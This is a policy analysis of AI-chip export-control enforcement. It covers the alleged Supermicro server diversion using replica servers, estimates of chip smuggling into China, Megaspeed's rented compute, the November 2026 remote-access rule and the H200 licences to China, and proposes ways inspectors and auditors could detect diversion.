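Supermicro's compliance staff had doubts about this customer, and as the orders grew, they put shipments on hold and began audits. According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang allegedly got around these checks. The two men allegedly worked to lift the holds, while Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying.

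The defendants allegedly set out thousands of replica servers at the sites where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Supermicro audited one warehouse in August 2025, and some of the replicas from that audit allegedly appeared again when the BIS officer came in December.

### What an inspector could see

BIS calls an end-use check made after delivery a post-shipment verification. Prosecutors say that before this one, Sun and another broker put labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas and packed them in Supermicro's boxes. The brokers evidently expected the officer only to count boxes and read serial numbers, which would not show whether the servers were real.

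According to the indictment, Sun also made false statements to the officer. Avellar and Grunewald note an allegation that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

An inspector could have asked some useful questions without any technical skill. Servers earn money only when they are running, and they lose value every month, so a buyer with a warehouse full of boxed servers should have a good explanation. The inspector could also have asked where Company-1 planned to plug them in. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. If 760 H100s need about a megawatt, 80,000 chips need more than 100 megawatts, and many of these were newer models that draw more power than an H100. Faking a 100-megawatt data centre for a visiting inspector is much harder than forging a lease. Avellar and Grunewald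 make the related point that an inspector without a list of serial numbers can still learn a lot from a building too small for the chips it supposedly holds.

The Justice Department did not say in its announcement what first made investigators suspicious. The most striking evidence it published is surveillance footage of Sun and the broker preparing the replicas. Prosecutors also cite encrypted messages in which the defendants discussed where in China to send the servers and how to hide the scheme from Supermicro's compliance team and the government.

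It is also unclear whether the officer noticed anything wrong, or whether investigators were already interested in the warehouse, so the replicas may not have fooled BIS. But the cameras recorded work done before the officer arrived, and an ordinary visit would not have produced that evidence.

### One guilty plea and the remaining charges

On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four conspiracy counts: violating export controls, smuggling goods out of the United States, defrauding the country and obstructing justice. The obstruction count was not in the March indictment. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists these counts but attributes the account of the replicas and the false statements to the indictment. Pleading guilty means admitting the crime but not everything prosecutors have written about it, so the replicas and false statements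 are still best treated as allegations.

Sun's plea also proves nothing against the other two. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Sun's plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027.

Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that Liaw's trial, planned for November 2026, will now start in March 2027. His lawyer had told the court about a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro, which might matter to the defence.

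Supermicro has cut ties with all three men. Its chief executive argued that they had deceived the company too. In August, Supermicro said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Its independent directors have opened their own investigation, which also covers the company's export compliance programme.

Taiwanese prosecutors also indicted nine people in August 2026 over an alleged scheme to export AI servers, and Supermicro's shares fell 4.8% that afternoon, according to Prior's *Super Micro (NASDAQ: SMCI) Stock Price Slides* (2026).

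### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with cases described by prosecutors and journalists, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered schemes. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China, where selling these chips is legal, by the number of chips a typical seller handles.

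| Method | Median (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Known cases of diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Sellers in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The first method depends mostly on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, so the method multiplies the number of known smuggled chips by four. If the true share were 10%, the right multiplier would be ten. The guess draws on research about tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

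Two cases make up most of the estimated total from known cases, which is about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company covered in the next section, for about 111,000. Neither figure has been proved in court, and Epoch AI allows that far fewer of these chips may have reached China. If the Megaspeed allegations are wrong, the total would be much lower.

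The combined range is narrower than either of the original ranges partly because Epoch AI averaged them. Averaging reduces uncertainty only to the extent that the two methods have different errors, and they may share some because they rely on some of the same press reports.

Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock on offer implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Overall, it estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The overlap only partly supports the newer figure, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its seller model from CNAS.

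Customs records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The mismatch runs the opposite way from the one in the Russian trade, which makes sense if smugglers lie to customs officers in Malaysia but have no need to in China. A gap this large in a single product stands out, even though trade data would miss most individual shipments. But it can't show which servers contained controlled chips.

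New cases keep appearing, including one that was not on Epoch AI's list in April. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company in California, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries, and an FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government. These too are only allegations.

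### What BIS can check

BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide, across all controlled products. One export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. That officer's territory includes Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, four of the five countries that the November rule singles out for diversion risk. BIS had 11 such officers worldwide, according to a Senate report. A Commerce Department spokesman replied that the BIS budget had been "stagnant for a decade", Tom's Hardware reported.

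The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal 2027, which is less than the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks of 2025.

More money would help only if BIS also managed its checks better. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong. In fiscal 2024, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports for a check, about one in 10,000, though most of the others were presumably harmless goods.

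BIS's handling of the checks it did select is harder to excuse. Of 642 checks in five years, 99 were still open when the auditors looked. Nobody had carried out 23 of them. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but staff had not rated the results or sent them to a supervisor. Half of those 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, staff failed to open investigations in five cases and left Chinese companies with bad results off a watch list in 13.

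Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The case system can't send reminders, so a supervisor has to open each file to see whether it is overdue. The 23 missed checks covered only $1.75 million of goods, so the direct harm was probably small, but the cause was much like the overlooked email that delayed the Army's serial numbers for Ukraine. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations. In May 2026 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had also criticised how BIS chose high-risk shipments to check for diversion to Russia and Belarus.

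### Better inspections

Avellar and Grunewald propose several fixes, two of which respond directly to the Supermicro indictment. They discuss costs but do not model them formally, so most of their proposals have no cost estimate.

The first fix is to check that the servers work. Inspectors would examine labels for signs of tampering, pick a random sample of chips and test whether the equipment runs. In a stronger version, they would switch on a sampled chip and request an attestation from it, which is a message signed with a secret key inside the chip. A replica has no such key, so this check would very probably have exposed the alleged scheme.

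Switching on a server takes time and a technician. A boxed server must first be unpacked and connected to power and cooling, which gives the seller a reason to insist that the buyer install servers soon after delivery. The test is weak if the buyer's staff choose which machines to switch on, since a dishonest buyer could keep a few real ones to pass it. A later section gives the number of chips an inspector has to sample.

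Avellar and Grunewald also want the company to submit its representatives' names and credentials before the visit, so that inspectors can check them at the door. But the buyer writes that list, and if Company-1's executives were part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege, they could have put an impostor on it. Inspectors would do better to telephone the law firm themselves. A genuine employee can also lie, so the list is worth requiring mainly because it costs almost nothing.

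### Video

Live video saves the cost of travel. In one version, an employee carries a camera through the data centre while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a certain rack or hold up a code. In the other, fixed cameras monitor the site. Each camera has a digital certificate that shows which device made the recording, and each is in view of another camera that would film anyone tampering with it.

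Avellar and Grunewald rate both versions "medium" and worry most about AI-generated video replacing the real footage. The equipment is also not quite ready, because the cameras that nuclear inspectors use are not sold commercially. One ordinary model looked suitable, but Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that it records location and time.

A live video tour would have had the same problem as the visit to Company-1's warehouse, because a good replica also looks real on a screen. To detect a replica, the auditor would have to ask staff to switch a server on and show the result. Fixed cameras look more promising, since continuous recording caught the replicas being prepared in this case. But those recordings helped because investigators obtained them. A buyer that controls its own cameras can switch them off or delete the files, so the footage should go straight to the auditor.

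### Calling in chips at random

In a random return, BIS would choose a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would identify the chip and send it back.

The burden on an honest owner looks small because data centres already replace failed chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. BIS could also lend the owner a spare while it has the original chip.

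The government would have to build a register of chip owners, and its posts would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few risky places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The register would miss chips that had changed hands unless resellers and foreign governments cooperated.

Two days might also be long enough to fly a lent chip back from China to Malaysia. Getting a chip back would be much harder after a sale, because the new owner would have to take apart a running server to help a broker pass a test. Company-1's servers had allegedly gone to many customers in China, so a few dozen requests for particular chips would probably have revealed that most were missing. Staff would still need to switch on each chip that arrived, because otherwise a relabelled one could pass.

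Location checks based on signal delay (covered in a later section) would be cheaper to repeat than inspections, but they don't work on a server that is still in its box.

### Who pays the auditor

Because BIS has so few officers, Grunewald and a co-author propose using accredited private auditors. Importers of certain goods would have to hire one, and BIS would approve the auditor's plan and penalise a firm that failed to carry it out. Accounting firms and companies that already inspect factories and cargo could apply for accreditation.

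They estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of what the chips cost. That is roughly $3,000 an inspection, which seems low for a visit that includes travel and several hours with a technician, although they call it an upper bound. Even at ten times the price, auditing would add only 0.05% to the cost of the chips, so expense is not a good reason to reject the idea.

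Frequent visits would not catch replicas if the auditor only reads stickers. The six-month target is also slow compared with an alleged diversion of $510 million in a few weeks.

The greater weakness is that the importer would choose and pay the auditor. An importer that plans to divert chips will look for an auditor who doesn't open boxes, and an honest importer may want the cheapest one. BIS can easily tell whether an auditor made its visits, but not how thorough they were. Making the seller pay instead would not remove the problem. Supermicro ran its own audits of Company-1, and prosecutors say a manager who wanted the sales had arranged for the "friendly" auditor.

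The importer could still pay for the audits if it had no say in choosing the auditor. It could pay a fixed fee into a common fund that pays the auditors, whom BIS would assign at random and change regularly. BIS officers could repeat a small share of the inspections without warning to find out which auditing firms miss problems. Grunewald estimates that BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run an auditor programme, and repeat inspections would probably add to that. Those staff would also have to act on the reports promptly, and BIS failed to do so after 99 of its own checks in China and Hong Kong.

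## Megaspeed and rented computing power

In the alleged Supermicro scheme, brokers had to ship servers to China and fill a warehouse with replicas. A data centre can serve a forbidden customer without moving its chips, by renting them out over the internet.

A customer can also carry data to the chips by hand instead of sending it over a network. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home.

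Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed companies to rent chips to Chinese customers if the chips stayed outside China, according to Thairath Online. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, built a large business renting chips to such customers. American officials suspect that it also sent some of its chips to China, which would have been illegal.

### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. It was the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company whose owners include the Chinese government, until 7Road split it off in 2023. The split was essential to Megaspeed's business because a Chinese subsidiary could not legally have bought the AI chips, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to company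 filings cited in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026).

By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing 136,000 processors, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records cited by Crypto News Navigator. Most of the first $2 billion or so of hardware came from Aivres, a Californian company. Its Chinese parent, Inspur, has been on an American blacklist since 2023 for supporting China's military, but Aivres could buy from Nvidia freely because it is based in the United States.

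A human resources manager at Megaspeed told The New York Times that most of its clients were Chinese. Thairath Online names the technology company Alibaba as one of them.

### Nvidia inspects its customer

In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. The equipment might have been waiting for power and cooling, or Megaspeed might have been keeping it ready to ship elsewhere. Three people told The New York Times that American officials shared their concerns with Nvidia after the visit. Megaspeed still received about $1 billion more in Nvidia technology by mid-2025.

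Nvidia's compliance team concluded that Megaspeed's owner was a company outside China "with no China shareholders". Nvidia staff visited Megaspeed's sites several times, and in October 2025 a spokesman said they had "found no evidence of diversion". He described the business as "a small commercial cloud".

That description is hard to reconcile with 136,000 processors. More than half of the imported hardware was Blackwell chips, which are newer and faster than the H100, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of them in the data centres. Bloomberg's reporting, as summarised by Epoch AI, suggests that the Malaysian sites held tens of thousands fewer chips than Megaspeed had imported. An Nvidia official said that the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number missing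 from the data centres.

A full count could have settled whether any chips had been diverted, and Nvidia was better placed than anyone to do one because it knows which chips it has made. Without a count, "no evidence of diversion" means only that the visitors saw nothing suspicious. The visits were also a poor way to find out who was using the chips.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to accept Megaspeed's account, because Morgan Stanley had projected that Megaspeed would buy up to $3.2 billion more of Nvidia's computers over the following year. But Nvidia had sold about $115 billion of data-centre products in 2024, so it could have afforded to lose the customer. There was also a possible conflict of interest. According to a Reuters story on AsiaOne, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had been in a relationship with a senior Megaspeed executive.

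To Nvidia's credit, it put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before BIS blacklisted the company. But Nvidia did so only after BIS had asked for its sales records, and four months later its spokesman was still defending Megaspeed in public. The listing may have been a precaution. Even so, it would take little effort to require sellers to tell BIS promptly when they stop serving a customer and why.

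The "no sell" list may also have had gaps. Customs records show that another batch of Blackwell chips reached Megaspeed in late 2025. The chips could have come from an older order or from a server maker's stock, and a halt to Nvidia's own sales might not have stopped either kind of shipment.

### The investigations

BIS opened its investigation in 2024. On 24 June 2025 its agents did an end-use check at Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead, according to a joint statement from the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a less flattering account from The New York Times. By contrast, *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes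 the pause to the Justice Department. It also reports that prosecutors had not publicly charged Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026.

Singapore does not enforce American export controls, so its police have been investigating whether companies made false declarations about where servers were going. The servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police needed foreign records to learn whether they had gone further. In *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complains that Supermicro, which was relevant to the investigation, gave only limited cooperation. American authorities gave little help with this despite repeated requests.

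In February 2026 the Singaporean police concluded they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They also judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, and barred her from returning. Singapore's prime minister said on 24 November that the investigation of Megaspeed would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

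The day before, BIS had announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. They now need a licence for anything subject to US export rules, and BIS will refuse by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred.

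Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Megaspeed is paying for the census, so the count's value will depend on whether outsiders can compare the serial numbers with Nvidia's records. The count also comes more than two years after the BIS official saw the boxes. Tom's Hardware reports that a data-centre company owned by Bain Capital has since removed Megaspeed as a tenant, so some chips may have moved or changed hands.

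### The November 2026 rule

The United States had sometimes dealt with remote access by bargaining with individual companies. In 2024, for example, it made the Emirati company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms to keep access to Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder. The November rule instead applies to data centres anywhere in the world.

An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China, Macau or other embargoed countries. BIS decides applications case by case.

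A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, which gives the earlier figure for the limit:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, has a TPP of about 36,000, so only about 330 of them reach the limit. Large Chinese companies rent far more than that. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) describes a plan for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to use 36,000 B200s through Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm. Those chips would supply about 1.3 billion TPP, more than 100 times the limit.

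BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", so an operator can't avoid the limit just by splitting a customer's chips between two connected buildings. Linked data centres are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If sites must do all three to count as linked, operators could avoid the definition by leaving one out.

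The rule also covers changes of use after the sale. Suppose a Malaysian data centre buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and two years later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. It would then need a licence, as would a later owner who had no part in the original sale. But the American seller might never hear about the change.

Data centres already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they may face restrictions on future exports. Some may dispute whether their earlier arrangements were illegal, since Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions on this point "contestable". The limit could also change, because BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

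ByteDance could use rented chips to choose videos for TikTok users without counting those chips towards the limit, because commercial recommender systems are exempt. However, w.media describes the company's Malaysian plan as AI research and development.

The separate licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other high-risk countries applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are, so BIS can ask questions before the chips are shipped. If the requirement had existed in 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary would have needed a licence for its purchases.

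### Ownership and billing records

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for indirect Chinese ownership. Megaspeed's case shows how little a company register may reveal about ownership. Megaspeed is owned by a shell company. The New York Times traced the shell company's address to an accounting firm, where staff did not know how to reach its owner. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit networks, says that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Nvidia's finding of "no China shareholders" could be formally correct even if somebody in China controls Megaspeed.

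Asking who paid for the chips might be more informative. According to AsiaOne, Megaspeed's cash-flow statement for 2024 showed less than $1 million going to investments, though its assets grew by almost $3 billion that year. Loans, supplier credit or customers' deposits may explain the difference. Any of these would leave contracts that an auditor could read. A lender or a customer that paid in advance may also have more influence over a company than its registered owner.

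Blacklists have a similar problem with ownership, because the owners of a listed company could set up another one. BIS listed seven companies by name. A broader rule that would cover affiliates of blacklisted companies is on hold until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

Once the chips are running, the best evidence is the provider's billing and allocation logs, which record how many chips each account received and for how long. Because a dishonest provider can edit these logs or bill a front company, an auditor should compare them with contracts and bank payments. If a small trading company in Singapore spends $5 million a month on computing and gets the money from a company in Shenzhen, the auditor has good reason to investigate.

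### Auditing the computing power supplied

An auditor can also check whether the logs account for all the chips. One chip running for one hour is a chip-hour, and the unexplained amount is:

U = N × H − B − I

N is the number of chips and H is the number of hours in the period. B is the number of chip-hours that the provider used itself or billed to identified customers, and I is the number of chip-hours spent idle or under repair.

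Suppose a data centre has 2,000 H100s. In a 30-day month, or 720 hours, they provide 1,440,000 chip-hours, and the auditor finds the following:

| Use | Chip-hours | Average number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | 396,000 | 550 |
| Other customers | 684,000 | 950 |
| Idle or under repair | 144,000 | 200 |
| Unexplained | 216,000 | 300 |

The Chinese companies used an average of 550 × 15,800, or about 8.7 million TPP, which is below the limit. If they also used the unexplained chips, the total would be 850 × 15,800, or about 13.4 million TPP, which is above it. The auditor can ask the provider to explain the gap, though the gap does not prove a breach.

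Monthly averages can hide a breach of the limit. A customer that uses 1,500 H100s for ten days and none for the other twenty averages 500 for the month, although it had access to almost twice the limit during those ten days. TPP measures how much computing power is available at one time, so auditors need hourly logs as well as monthly bills.

The provider could also hide forbidden work by reporting busy chips as idle. Electricity records help check this, since a busy H100 draws up to 700 watts and an idle one far less. But 200 busy chips reported as idle would add only about 120 kilowatts at a site that already draws more than two megawatts, and the difference would be easy to miss unless each rack had its own meter.

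Declaring work as a recommender system would be easier still, because allocation logs record who used the chips but not what they used them for. Testing such a claim requires checking the work itself, which a later section discusses.

### Splitting use across providers

Suppose a Chinese company rents 600 H100s from each of three unconnected providers. Each provider supplies about 9.5 million TPP, which is under the limit, so three honest audits would find nothing wrong. But the company has 1,800 H100s in total, or about 28 million TPP, which is more than twice the limit. As Morrison Foerster describes the rule, this would apparently need no licence, because the limit applies to one data centre or a linked group and not to everything a customer rents.

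Splitting chips between distant sites makes it much harder to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. But a company can easily divide up smaller experiments or the work of running finished models. Each site is also useful on its own, since by the earlier estimate about 800 H100s could reach the European Union's threshold for systemic risk in a year.

BIS could deal with much of this by requiring providers to report covered customers once their use reaches a threshold well below the limit, perhaps 1 million TPP, or about 63 H100s. It could then add up each parent company's use across providers. Some foreign providers would object to giving the American government their customer lists, and their countries' privacy laws might forbid it. The totals would also be too low if the Chinese company rented through three front companies whose ownership BIS could not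 trace.

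## H200 sales to China: conditions checked on paper

The November rule covers Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Ten months earlier, the United States had made it possible for them to buy chips for use in China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to "approved customers" there in exchange for a 25% surcharge, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processing performance, so its TPP is also about 15,800.

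The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions and took effect on 15 January. Until then, BIS presumed it would refuse a licence to send chips like the H200 to China. It now reviews applications case by case when the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the exporter certifies a list of facts. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips are too powerful. BIS still presumes refusal when a Chinese company wants to use the chips outside China, so Tencent could get H200s for Shenzhen more easily than for Malaysia.

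### Who supplies the evidence

The exporter files its certifications with the application or, at the latest, before the chips leave the United States. Much of the information comes from the buyer.

| Condition | Source of the evidence | What could change after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Exports to China are at most 50% of the product's US sales | Exporter's sales figures | Little, since the exporter calculates the share when it applies |
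| American customers face no delays, and the exports take no factory capacity from them | Exporter's supply data | Shortages could develop |
| No military or weapons use, and no blacklisted parties | Exporter's confirmation | The buyer could change the use or lend the chips |
| KYC checks to prevent unauthorised remote access | Buyer's description, passed on by the exporter | Staff could stop doing the checks |
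| A list of remote users from China and seven other countries | Buyer or another party to the sale | The buyer could take on new customers |
| No transfer of trained model weights to undisclosed users | Exporter, through the buyer if necessary | Anyone with access could copy the files |
| Physical security at the buyer's site | Exporter's description | The buyer could move the chips |
| The chip performs as the exporter stated | Independent American laboratory, before each shipment | Very little |

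The rule does not schedule an inspection or require a report after delivery for any of these conditions. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, which allows later visits but does not commit it to any. Its recent record is not reassuring. Auditors found that 99 of its 642 checks in China and Hong Kong were still open.

The laboratory is the only outside party that has to supply evidence. It must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It doesn't have to test every chip, but it chooses the sample itself, which makes it harder for an exporter to prepare a few good chips for testing.

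These tests cover only the hardware, although the press release for the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes them as verifying "performance and security". They could stop an exporter from passing off a more powerful chip as an H200, but they can't assess the safety of an AI model, because the buyer trains the model after the test.

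The 50% cap looks like the easiest condition to check because it only requires comparing two sales figures. If Nvidia has sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it may export at most 500,000 to China. BIS can check the Chinese figure against export filings, but it depends on Nvidia for the American figure. A chip that an American front company bought and then smuggled abroad could also count as an American sale and so raise the cap.

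The list of remote users is harder to keep accurate. The rule requires a list of intended users but sets no date for updating it, so a Chinese cloud company that names 200 customers in June might not report the 50 more it signs up in August. BIS could ask for the company's invoices each quarter and compare them with the list, much as it exposed ZTE by asking for pay records.

### Few deliveries, then a halt

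The Chinese government was the first obstacle to the sales. By mid-May BIS had cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*.

The Chinese government reportedly had several reasons for resisting the sales. AI Directory, citing The New York Times, reports that customs officials told agents the chips should not enter the country. Officials also told technology companies to avoid buying them except in narrow cases, partly because the United States could later cut off the supply. Particle News adds that China was tightening its reviews of foreign technology in critical systems, and that the plan to send the chips through the United States had raised suspicion. China also objects to tracking features in American chips, which the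 next section covers, and wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In early November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong. At 760 chips per megawatt, running them would take nearly 800 megawatts.

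That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At that total, 600,000 H200s would have cost $4,000 each, a small fraction of the normal price. Sales in the previous quarter were too small to make up the difference. Either the Hong Kong figure is too high or Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold.

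If anything like 600,000 chips are in storage, they are worth inspecting in person. The exporter had to describe security at the buyer's site, which may be quite different from security at a Hong Kong warehouse. Boxed chips are easy to count and move, as the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases suggest.

Kress also announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping these products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Nvidia announced a board committee on national security, export controls and trade risk the same day, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

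### The licence records

Two days later Congress published figures that BIS had kept confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) shows that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The committee also says Nvidia proposed to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" as intermediaries. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

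Almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). If these were all H200s, they would have nearly as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025. To export them all within the 50% cap, Nvidia would need to have sold about 1.16 million H200s in the United States.

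BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked for. This could mean that it was strict, but some of the other applications may still have been pending. It was also unclear how many of the approved chips had reached China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

All four of those buyers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some of them only after BIS had approved their licences. The approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, which defines military users in its own way and doesn't refer to the Pentagon's list. Still, BIS was accepting assurances of no military use from companies that the Pentagon considered tied to China's military. BIS should at least explain what evidence persuaded it.

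### Empty offices

Some of the smaller approved companies were harder to find. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), the Turkish version of a New York Times investigation, describes a visit to the registered address of New Matrix, which BIS had cleared to build H200s into servers. The address was an unfinished, empty office in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing.

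Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises the rest of the investigation. New Matrix was 17 months old, and the park's managers had no record of it. Two of its main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the United States blacklisted in 2024, and two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with that firm. In September the newspaper had found an apparently unused office at another approved company, Maginfra. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, the blacklisted parent of Megaspeed's supplier Aivres. Other approved companies reportedly had ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers. In all, BIS had cleared about two dozen companies to buy or handle H200s.

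None of this proves diversion. A young company may register at an address before it moves in, and two companies can share owners and still be separate. The Taiwanese article *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026) notes that nobody faces charges and that no public evidence shows New Matrix's chips going to anyone who should not have them.

But a server assembler needs a workshop, and BIS should know where it is before approving the company. The most basic purpose of a pre-licence check is to confirm that the buyer exists. A single visit to the industrial park would have led officials to ask the same questions the reporters did.

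BIS told the newspaper that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks, and that it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. The new officers could make a real difference, but neither figure explains how New Matrix passed its review. Nvidia's spokesman said it would be illogical for China's military to rely on American chips, and that Beijing was strictly limiting H200 imports. His reply addresses whether the military would want the chips, but it doesn't establish who owns New Matrix.

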